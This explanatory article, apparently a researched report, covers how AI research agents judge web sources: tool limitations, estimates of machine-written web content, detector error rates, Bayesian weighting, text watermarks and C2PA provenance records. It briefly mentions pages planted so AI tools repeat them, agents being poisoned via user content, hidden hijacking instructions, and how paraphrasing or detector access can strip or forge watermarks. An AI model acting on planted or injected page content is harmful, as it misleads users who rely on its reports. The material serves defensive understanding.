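# How research agents should weigh web sources of unknown human or machine origin

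## What does a research agent know about the pages it reads?

A research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a cited answer or report. OpenAI and Google each offer one called Deep Research, and open systems include STORM and OmniThink. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes these agents as an alternative to ordinary web search, including for questions about money, health and what to buy.

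A research agent bases most of what it writes on web pages, and it rarely knows much about who published them. A given page may be the work of a person, a language model, or a person using a model. Its text may be a copy of another page, or someone may have put it online so that AI tools would repeat it. The *origin* of a page is who or what produced its text. *Provenance* is the traceable history of a page or a claim: where it first appeared, who issued it and how it changed afterwards. An agent can sometimes establish both by searching further, but it starts with what its tools return, which is much less than a person with a browser gets.

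### From question to report

Suppose a user asks a research agent, late in 2026, whether AI has solved any famous open problem in mathematics. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the agent's work into planning, developing search questions, exploring the web and generating the report. Some systems also divide the work among several models. In the research product of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a lead agent plans a strategy and launches subagents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. A separate agent handles the citations.

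Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent's tools to search and fetch, plus the decision to stop. A search returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The commercial version described in Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns the address, the title, some content and a "page age", which is the date of the site's last update. It has no field for the author or the date of first publication. In the documentation's own example, a search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon returns his Wikipedia article with a page age of April 30, 2025, which doesn't show when the birth date was added to the article or who added it.

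For the mathematics question, the list could easily contain the same news story three times. The Associated Press story *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) appeared under almost the same headline on the websites of KCLU, a local US station, the newspaper Newsday and ABC News (2026). In its hidden metadata, KCLU's page names the Associated Press as author and gives an address at NPR, the US public radio network, as "canonical", which tells search engines where the authoritative copy is. Newsday's page also credits the Associated Press in a hidden field, but gives its own address as canonical. ABC's page names "ABC News" as author and gives its own address as canonical, and the main clue in its metadata that the story came from a wire service is the word "wireStory" in the address. The search tool passes on the addresses and drops the rest, so an agent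 that goes by titles and addresses would count three news organisations.

Search ranking also biases which pages agents read. In June 2025, Anthropic's engineers reported that their early agents kept choosing content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. To correct this, the engineers added rules about source quality to the prompts, according to their account as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Agents also sometimes rely on search-result snippets without opening the pages. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did this in 20 of 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and MiroThinker-30B did it in 17. These rates are probably out of date because newer models have overtaken both. Relying on snippets still has an advantage, though, because they take less processing than full pages.

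When the agent does open a page, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives it the address, the title, the text and the time of retrieval. A byline or a publication date gets through only if it happens to stand in the text. The text may come from a stored copy that is older than the live page, the tool cuts it off at whatever limit the developer has set, and pages that assemble themselves with JavaScript are out of reach. Many sites also turn automated visitors away. In Yu and colleagues' BrowseComp runs, MiroThinker met such a block in 392 of 4,666 steps, about one in twelve. This probably tilts what agents read, since a site that wants AI tools to repeat its content has no reason to block them. (Pages can also carry hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent or extract private data, which is a separate security problem; the concern here is false or weak evidence.)

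*PIXELRAG* (2026) tested giving the model a page's HTML, the code that records its structure, instead of plain text. Retrieval worked about as well, but the tags overwhelmed the model that had to read the result, and accuracy fell on nearly every benchmark. So most systems use an extractor, a program that keeps the words and discards the markup. Extractors differ in what they keep. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) shows one deleting the code samples from a programming tutorial while another keeps them but destroys their spacing. *UniACE* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which menus, cookie notices and advertisements are left mixed in with the article. Some agents receive only part of a page. *Needle in the Web* (2025) notes that Search-R1, an open-source agent, receives only the pieces that contain part of the search snippet, so it misses a qualification three paragraphs further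 down.

Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, measured how much supporting text is lost between an English Wikipedia page and the model that reads it. They had a model quote the passages on each source page that support a known answer, then looked for those quotations at every later stage. Extraction lost 1% of the quoted fragments of paragraphs, 16% of table cells and 44% of table captions. Of the table cells that survived word for word, 31% ended up in a block of text without the column headings needed to interpret them. When one test question asked who produced the film *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory*, the model named the director, because the extractor had dropped the two producers' names, which were in a list inside a table cell. The supporting quotations reached the model word for word for 59.5% of the questions, although the right page was among the pages behind the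 top ten results for 92.7%. Some of that gap comes from harmless reformatting. The experiment also used an index built in advance, so the figures for an agent that fetches live pages will differ.

Losing a page's layout makes it harder to judge as well as to read, because position and typeface often mark an article as sponsored or separate it from the comments under it. Links can be lost too. Even Tessera, a system designed to preserve structure, removes the small citation numbers that connect a sentence in Wikipedia to its reference. The search tool also doesn't report which other sites link to a page, or what else its author has written and got wrong. The model can fill some of these gaps from memory. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that many models recognise a publisher from its name or web address, but unevenly, and warns that this leaves room for invented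 identities designed to mislead them.

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant for laboratories that loses information at three steps, from quotation to note, note to section, and section to finished document. A subagent reads the whole paper and returns a compact result, so the model running the conversation never receives the paper itself. To limit the loss, the system writes each note as a record with fixed fields, including the claim, the supporting quotation and the reference, and drafts the report from the original quotations. It also records whether it read each source's full text, its abstract or only a snippet. If it cannot find an author, it writes "unknown", because a model tends to read an empty field as "not applicable". Even so, the reading agent misinterpreted a real sentence in about 9% of its positive answers.

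The agent's last step is to write the report. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 100 runs each of two open research systems. In 10 runs of one and 23 of the other, the agent overlooked a conflict between sources or relied too much on a source it had met early. In 25 and 80 runs, respectively, it made claims that the retrieved evidence did not support. Other experiments directly measure how often false pages survive into reports. The report's reader knows even less about the sources than the agent did. A citation from Anthropic's search tool consists of an address, a title and up to 150 characters of text, so citations to three copies of one news agency story would look like three separate sources.

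### Machine-written, false, derivative, planted

A web page can have any one of four properties without the other three, though people who worry about AI-generated content often treat them as one. A page is *machine-written* if a language model generated or substantially rewrote its text. It is *false* if its claim is wrong. It is *derivative* if it takes its claim from another page and adds no evidence. It is *planted* if somebody published it so that search tools would retrieve it and repeat its claim.

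In December 2026 Anthropic released a paper that it credits to an internal Claude model. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. The paper is machine-written, true and original. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version of the proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it.

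A page can be merely false, like the Reddit comment behind the best-known blunder of Google's AI Overviews, which once advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. Zhang and colleagues trace the advice to a joke that was 11 years old at the time. A person wrote it long before language models could have, without copying it or having an AI tool in mind. KCLU's copy of the Associated Press story is merely derivative. It is an accurate report from a human newsroom, which the station republished for its own audience.

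A page can be planted to get cited by AI tools and still be true, written by a person and based on the publisher's own testing. Such pages must be common. For example, a vacuum cleaner maker might test its new model, find that the battery lasts 60 minutes, and have a copywriter write up the result with the statistics and quotations that make AI tools more likely to cite a page. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

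Many pages have all four properties at once, which is why the confusion persists. How much of the web is machine-written and how often those pages are wrong are empirical questions. But an agent that discards every page it suspects is machine-written would discard the proof and keep the advice about the glue.

### Who is speaking, and what they are claiming

Psychologists and media researchers have long distinguished the credibility of a source from the credibility of a message. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, define source credibility as people's attitude towards whoever a message comes from. That attitude can rest on general assumptions about a type of source, such as government agencies, or on what third parties report about the source. The credibility of a message depends on how well it fits with everything else the agent knows and on any support given for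 it. The two can differ, as when a reliable newspaper prints something implausible or an anonymous account posts a calculation that anyone can check.

Schuster and colleagues tested how a source's identity affects the answers of 13 open-weight models. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and products, with both versions equally plausible, and measured how much a model's answers shifted when they attributed each version to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. That ranking is a sensible default when there is no other evidence. But when asked directly which source was more credible, the models contradicted the preference shown in their answers in 38 of 195 comparisons.

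The two judgements also influence each other. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) examines models that rate the strength of an argument under different bylines, and finds that their judgements about the source affect the score they give the argument. In different conversations, the same model put forward both the rule that an argument stands on its merits whoever makes it and the rule that one should consider the source. The first rule suits a page that carries its own support, such as a formal proof, because the agent can have the support checked and the author hardly matters. The second is needed when a page offers only its author's word, since most of the evidence is then who the author is.

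A related distinction is between a primary source and a report of it. The primary source for a claim is where it was first made or recorded, such as a paper, a dataset, a court's judgment or a company's own statement. For a theorem, the primary source is the proof, and a news agency's story about the theorem is a report. But the label depends on the claim. If the agency's reporter interviewed the mathematician, the story is a primary source for what he said and a report of what he proved. A primary source is also not necessarily candid. The vacuum cleaner company, for example, is the primary source on its own battery test. Going back to the primary source lets the agent examine the support for a claim directly and avoid any errors introduced by later reports.

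### How far one page should move a belief

Probability theory gives these judgements a common unit, the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) uses this ratio to measure the strength of an argument. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither.

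Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form with odds, as *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* explains:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent meets a surprising claim and judges, before reading any page about it, that one in ten claims of this kind is true. The prior odds are 1 to 9. The agent then finds a page that asserts the claim, and estimates that it would find such a page 40% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%. The page has roughly tripled the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true, and reaching even odds would have taken a ratio of 9.

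Agents and people tend to consider only how likely a page is to make a claim if the claim is true, but how likely it is to make the claim if it is false matters too. The vacuum cleaner company would very likely publish its 60-minute figure if it were true. It might well publish the same figure if the true one were 45, in which case the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the page is weak evidence, even though the figure is correct in this case. A second copy of the Associated Press story would appear on some local site whether or not the agency had its facts right, so it adds almost nothing for an agent that has already read the first. Machine authorship counts against a claim only to the extent that it lowers the ratio, for instance because the model would have written the same sentence whether or not it was true.

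An agent has to estimate these numbers itself. The harder one to estimate is the probability that a page like this would exist if its claim were false. That probability depends on who published the page, why, and what source they used, and the search and fetch tools have no fields for any of these.

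## How much of the web is machine-written, and can an agent tell which pages are?

Researchers' estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from a tenth to half of pages, mostly because they count different things. The share matters even to an agent judging a single page, because if machine-written pages are rare, most pages that look machine-written will have been written by people.

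### Counting the pages

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), examined 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, using 49 snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026. It ran each page's text through Open Pangram, a *detector*, or classifier that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

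Many of the other pages are old. Among pages in the July snapshot dated after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%. That figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group, because only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector on a larger sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages. It added a second detector for English pages and a statistical model that corrects for both detectors' mistakes. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

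Both teams found large differences between types of web address:

| Domain | Flagged pages, early 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | Corrected estimate, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The order is the same in both columns, but Pew's .gov figure is based on about five flagged pages out of 669. That share is barely above the 0.2% to 0.4% of .gov pages the detector flagged before ChatGPT existed, so it isn't clear from Pew's data alone that government sites have changed.

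Visokay and colleagues also grouped domains by how many important sites link to them. They found machine-written text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least-connected group, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. An agent that reads far down the search results is therefore likely to meet more machine-written text.

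The highest well-known estimate comes from Graphite, a search marketing firm, which found that 49.9% of English articles newly published in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. The same article attributes most of the gap between Graphite's estimate and Pew's to sampling. Pew's researchers scored every English page in their sample, including forums, home pages and category listings. Graphite kept only pages of at least 100 words that were marked as articles in their code and that its classifier recognised as articles or lists.

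The two studies also used different thresholds. Pew's researchers counted any page that scored 0.2 or more on Open Pangram's scale from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), so a page that a person wrote and then polished with AI could qualify. Graphite counted an article only if the detector flagged most of its text, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite's stricter rule should have produced a lower share, so the difference in sampling must outweigh it.

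Whether the machine-written share is still growing also depends on which pages are counted. Axios reports that it has stayed at about half of new articles since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues count all pages, old and new, and found that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since. If the share of new articles held steady at half, the share of all pages would keep rising as new ones accumulated, but that alone wouldn't explain the faster growth. The volume of publishing or the mix of pages has probably changed too.

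### What AI search tools cite

An agent mostly reads pages that search tools choose, so the machine-written share of those pages is more relevant to it than the share of the whole web. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and collected the 26,266 URLs the tools cited. They could extract text from 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram's commercial detector, which rated about 16% of the sources as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

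Machine-written pages made up 27.8% of the sources cited by Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% of those cited by Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The overall figure of 16% leaves out sources with no readable text, but these shares include them in the total, which makes them lower. Nearly all the machine-written sources came from sites that the tools rarely cite. The 25 most-cited domains, which include Wikipedia and many government sites, supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the machine-written sources.

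In September 2026, the French news site Breizh-Info gave a much higher figure in a headline (*Intelligence artificielle. Plus de la moitié des sources citées par ChatGPT*, 2026). It reported that more than half of the sources cited by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok "seraient" written by AI, a French verb form journalists use to pass on claims without vouching for them. The headline doesn't name a study.

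The "over half" headline may come from Graphite's research. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work at Graphite, collected the sources that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. The detector GPTZero rated 38.9% of them as AI or mixed in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith also promised a further paper, and the headline may describe that one, but nobody has confirmed this. Until an agent finds the original study, it should treat "over half" as a lead to follow up and not as a measurement.

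For ChatGPT alone, Allaham and Diakopoulos found 7.3% and Druck and Smith found 42.7%. The choice of detector probably explains little of this gap, because when Allaham and Diakopoulos ran Pangram and GPTZero on the same 105 articles, Pangram flagged 72 and GPTZero flagged 73.

The questions are a more likely cause. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for comparisons between products, brands or places, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Marketers target these questions when they publish pages for AI tools to cite. Questions about health and politics more often lead to government sites and journals. An agent asked to recommend a vacuum cleaner should therefore expect many more machine-written sources than one asked about vaccine schedules.

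Timing may matter as well. In 2025 Graphite found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). But the firm used a different detector then, so the rise to 42.7% doesn't establish a trend.

### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

Most current detectors are *supervised classifiers*. Developers train a model on a large set of texts of known origin to recognise patterns of wording and sentence structure that separate human from machine-written text. Open Pangram is a small language model trained this way to tell human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated text apart.

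Another kind of detector needs no labelled examples. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their writing has lower perplexity under other models than human writing does. But some subjects produce high perplexity whoever writes about them. Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used, allows for this. It divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions for the same text are according to another model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Neither kind of detector depends on a watermark, a hidden signal that a developer can build into a model's output.

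A detector can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss machine-written text, or it can raise a *false alarm* on human text. Visokay and colleagues measured both. For misses, they used collections of texts of known origin:

| Share of machine-written texts caught | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English, fully machine-written | 72% | 73% |
| Other languages | 36% | 15% |
| English, co-written by a person and a model | 94% | 34% |

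These figures are based partly on texts that models wrote in 2023, and text from newer models may be harder or easier to detect. Pangram's commercial detector, Pangram 4, caught 71% of the same non-English texts, more than its open detector did.

The co-written texts were essays and scientific writing in which a model had typically produced about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram caught nearly all of them because its developers trained it to recognise partial AI involvement. But its flag doesn't show how much of the work the machine did, so a paper that a scientist drafted and a model polished could be flagged the same way as a content farm's article.

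Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms by testing detectors on web pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing machine-written text, and counting every flag as a mistake. They had set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. At that threshold, it flagged 4.5% of the old web pages that were only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to the sites' templates rather than to the writing. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages.

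Bestvater and colleagues ran the same Open Pangram model on pages of the same age from the same archive, but with a different threshold and sample, and it flagged only about 1%. A detector's error rate therefore depends on its setting and the kind of text, so an agent can't safely rely on the rate given on the developer's website.

Tests also tend to overstate detectors' accuracy when the testers generate the machine-written texts themselves. In 2025 Graphite reported that its detector missed only 0.6% of AI-written articles, but Axios noted that Graphite had generated those articles with a single model, GPT-4o. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested detectors under more realistic conditions, using a sample of 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If all 105 were machine-written, Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero missed 30%. People may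 have written some of them, in which case the detectors did better than that. The two detectors disagreed about 19 of the articles.

Short texts are harder still. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues left out every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text. An agent therefore can't run a detector on most search snippets, comments and product reviews, or on the short quotations in its citations.

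Classifying translated pages requires a definition of "machine-written" as well as an accurate detector. If a newspaper uses a language model to translate an article by a human reporter, a detector that flags the translation is right about the words, but an agent can't judge the reporting from that flag.

Detectors based on perplexity can wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language, who often use common words and simple constructions. It isn't clear how much this affects the newest detectors on web pages. Visokay and colleagues broke down their false alarms by language, length and type of site, but not by whether the writer was a native speaker or whether the page was a translation. An agent that discounts flagged pages could therefore discount these writers without anyone noticing.

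### Will detection keep working?

There is a mathematical argument that detection must get worse as models write more like people. Whatever its inner workings, a detector in effect picks out a set of possible texts and flags any text in that set. Its catch rate is the probability that a machine-written text falls in the set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a human one does. The difference between the two rates therefore can't be larger than the *total variation distance* between human and machine writing, which is the biggest difference in probability that any set of texts could give:

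catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

If the distance were 0.1, no detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% could catch more than 11% of machine-written texts. If it were zero, no detector could do better than guessing.

The standard reply is that a small difference in each sentence adds up over a long text. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's. Flagging every sentence that contains it would catch 60% of machine-written sentences but also flag 40% of human-written ones, which makes the test useless for single sentences. But for texts of 100 sentences, flagging those in which more than half the sentences contain the phrase would catch about 97% of machine-written texts and wrongly flag about 2% of human-written ones.

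The same example shows the limits of this reply. If the model improves until the phrase appears in 52% of its sentences and 48% of a person's, the detector needs about 2,600 sentences to do as well as before, and few web pages are that long. Pooling many pages from one site would help if the evidence on each page were independent, but the false alarms that Visokay and colleagues found were clustered by site. A template that triggers the detector will do so on every page that uses it.

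Both sides are right about the mathematics, so detection in practice depends on how much human and machine writing still differ. As of late 2026, they differ enough for the best commercial detectors to work fairly well on long English texts. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common in early 2026 as in early 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" was nearly three times as common. These changes are clear across thousands of pages, but neither habit can identify a particular page as machine-written, because people use both. An agent that judges by these habits alone has less evidence than one that uses a detector.

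### What a flag on one page is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, which is better than most of the results above. If 10% of 10,000 pages are machine-written, it would flag 950 of those 1,000 pages and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. So 91% of the flagged pages (950 of 1,040) would be machine-written.

Now suppose that only 1% of the pages are machine-written, as might be true of a collection that mostly predates ChatGPT. The same detector would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written pages and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so a flagged page would be machine-written only 49% of the time.

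The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the detector flags machine-written pages divided by the rate at which it flags human ones, which here is 95. If 10% of pages are machine-written, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 95 gives 95 to 9, or a 91% chance that a flagged page is machine-written. With Open Pangram's measured rates for English, a 72% catch rate and 4.5% false alarms, the ratio falls to 16. A flagged page would then have a 64% chance of being machine-written if 10% of pages are, and a 14% chance if 1% are.

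A flag from Open Pangram is even weaker evidence on pages that mix English with another language. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20% of such pages are machine-written. If the detector catches 72% of them, its 28.5% false-alarm rate means about six in ten flagged pages were written by people.

A missing flag isn't conclusive either. If 33% of English-only pages are machine-written, as estimated, then about one in eight of the pages that Open Pangram did not flag would still be machine-written.

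A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Pangram 4 and Open Pangram come from the same company and tend to miss the same texts, so Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their model to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Binoculars and Open Pangram make unrelated false alarms, and only 0.3% of 1.77 million old English-language pages were flagged by both. Even so, their agreement is probably not strong evidence that a page is machine-written, because the statistical model suggests that Binoculars does barely better than chance on real web pages, despite its good results on test collections.

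According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI. The organisers could at least question the author and ask for drafts, which an agent reading a web page usually can't do.

A date is sometimes better evidence than a detector's result. If an archive holds a copy of the same text from before 2022, a language model almost certainly didn't write it. The "page age" from a search tool is weaker evidence, and so is the date printed on the page, which a publisher can change.

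### Correcting a share for the detector's mistakes

Detector errors are easier to handle across many pages than on one. The share of pages that a detector flags is made up of the machine-written pages it catches and the human ones it flags by mistake. Solving for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

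Allaham and Diakopoulos's detector flagged 16% of cited sources as AI-written and caught about 69% of the articles in their test of reported AI sites. If it raised almost no false alarms, the true share would be about 23% (0.16/0.69). They treat 16% as a lower bound because the detector misses some AI-written articles.

Detector error explains only a small part of the gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. With Pew's false-alarm rate of about 1% and a catch rate of 72%, the formula would put Pew's corrected share at 0.09/0.71, or about 13%.

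Page selection explains more of the gap between the estimates. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which was 58% of the pages captured in the archive. Even if the same proportion applied to English pages and none of the excluded pages contained machine-written text, their 33% would fall only to about 19%. The different thresholds may account for some of the remaining gap. Differences in the text scored may also contribute, since Pew's researchers scored the whole body of each page and Visokay's team first removed menus and other boilerplate.

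An agent can get a better starting estimate from the type of page than from any single figure for the whole web. A recent commercial article comparing products could easily be machine-written, while a page on a government site probably isn't.

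## What can watermarks and signed provenance records establish?

Watermarks and signed provenance records are more direct evidence of a page's origin than a detector's estimate from style, because a model's developer or a file's publisher adds them deliberately. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file, stating who issued it and how they made or edited the file. European law now requires developers to mark machine-written text, so marks should become more common. As of December 2026, though, an ordinary research agent can't check for a text watermark and will probably find few articles with a signed record, so it can learn more by working out how old a page is.

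### How a text watermark works

The best-documented text watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. Google uses the watermark in its Gemini chatbot. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic also uses a version of it.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only the random pick:

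1. The system combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called the seed. The same four tokens and the same key always produce the same seed.
2. The seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. It does this several times over, to give several unrelated sets of scores. Without the key, the scores look random.
3. The system draws candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. With three rounds there are eight candidates. In each pair, the token with the higher score wins, and ties are random. Each round uses a different set of scores.
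4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token in the text.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing every candidate would take about a billion per token, so the software calculates the odds of each outcome instead. Readers don't seem to notice the watermark. In a test covering about 20 million responses, Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings barely changed.

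Someone with the key can check a text without access to the model by recalculating the scores of its tokens and averaging them. A person writing without the key cannot favour high-scoring tokens, so human text should average about 0.5. Watermarked text should average higher, and the detector flags any text whose average exceeds a chosen threshold.

A tournament with a single round shows why the length of a text matters, and why its subject does. There are two candidates. If they are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, which gives a probability of 3/4. If they are the same token, there is nothing to choose between and the probability stays at 1/2. So:

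expected average score = 1/2 + 1/4 × probability that the candidates differ

If the candidates differ 40% of the time, watermarked text averages 0.6. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detector would catch about 95% of watermarked texts at 400 tokens, about 70% at 200 tokens, and fewer than 20% at 50 tokens.

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, gets similar results. With a target of 1% false alarms, it catches about 95% of 400-token passages about psychology and 80% of 200-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 words, so most search snippets and many comments are too short to test reliably.

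### What weakens the signal

When a model has only one sensible next word, the two candidates are almost always the same, so choosing between them leaves almost no watermark signal. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". OpenAI found much lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology, and computer code has the same problem. This is a problem for research agents because the names, dates and figures they most need to check are the parts of a page that carry the least signal.

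Rewriting also weakens a watermark. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token disturbs up to five scores. If someone replaced a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of tokens (0.75 to the fifth power) would keep their original scores. Rijo reports a headline detection rate of 17% for textGrain after a quarter of the words change. The watermark researcher Jonas Geiping told Search Engine Journal that some paraphrases remove a watermark and others don't, and that removing one from a long document takes more than a light edit.

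Many texts never had a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues point out that it is hard to make people who run open models on their own computers apply one. Coverage is also uneven among the large companies. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that watermark their text worldwide, although six may not do so reliably if a developer changes the randomness settings. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would add watermarks to eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union over the following weeks, but its API customers have to turn the feature on themselves. So an article that someone in Ohio wrote with ChatGPT probably has no watermark.

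### Who can run the check, and what a match means

Checking for a watermark requires the developer's key or access to a detector that holds it. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, news organisations and independent researchers, and to some businesses. Unlimited access to a detector would also be a security risk, because someone could keep rewriting a text until the mark disappeared, or learn to forge the mark on text the model never wrote.

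An agent run by a fact-checking organisation might therefore get access to a detector, but most others won't. Each detector also covers only one company's models, so Anthropic's key can't identify text from ChatGPT.

Where an agent does have access, a match is strong evidence. At OpenAI's rates for 200-token passages, the likelihood ratio is 80 (an 80% detection rate divided by a 1% false positive rate). If the agent thought there was a 10% chance that an OpenAI model had helped write the passage, a match would raise that to about 90%. Watermarks should also be fairer than detectors that judge style, because a person who writes in simple, common words is no more likely to match a secret key than anyone else.

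These error rates still need testing on ordinary web pages. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, reports that one version of SynthID-Text's detector that must be trained on examples performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no rates of false alarms or misses.

A watermark match, like a detector's flag, reveals little about who did the thinking behind a text. Claude's translation of a human reporter's article carries a full watermark, because Claude chooses every word. An article Claude wrote may have no watermark left after a person thoroughly rewrites it. Anthropic says that a match can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

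### How a signed provenance record works

A signed record relies on cryptography instead of statistics. The main format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and records in this format are called Content Credentials. Some cameras and photo-editing programs create them, and Claude attaches them to several kinds of file.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes a record built from *assertions*, which are statements about a file, such as what program produced it and what edits followed. One assertion contains a *hash* of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. Software gathers the assertions into a *claim* and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up a *manifest*. The manifest comes with a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority vouches for the identity of whoever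 holds the key. Software that checks manifests keeps a *trust list* of the authorities it accepts.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner maker from earlier publishes its battery test as a signed PDF. An agent's checking software would verify it like this:

1. It finds the manifest and reads the assertions, the claim and the signature.
2. It calculates the hash of the PDF's content and compares it with the one in the record. If somebody had changed "60 minutes" to "90 minutes", the two would differ.
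3. It hashes the assertions and compares the results with the values in the claim, in case somebody altered the record itself.
4. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, which only the holder of the matching private key could have made.
5. It traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list, and checks that the certificate was in force at the time of signing.

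If every step succeeds, the record proves that the certificate holder signed this content and that nobody has changed it since. The agent can rule out a fake report from a competitor. But the company could have signed a false battery figure, so the record doesn't show that the battery lasts 60 minutes. The other assertions also depend on the signer's honesty. A signed statement that no AI was involved proves only that the company said so.

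The signer also may not be the author. A credential from Claude shows that Claude processed the file but doesn't identify the user. If step 5 fails because the certificate doesn't lead to a trusted authority, the name in it is very weak evidence of who signed the file, since anyone can create a certificate in any name.

### Records on text and web pages

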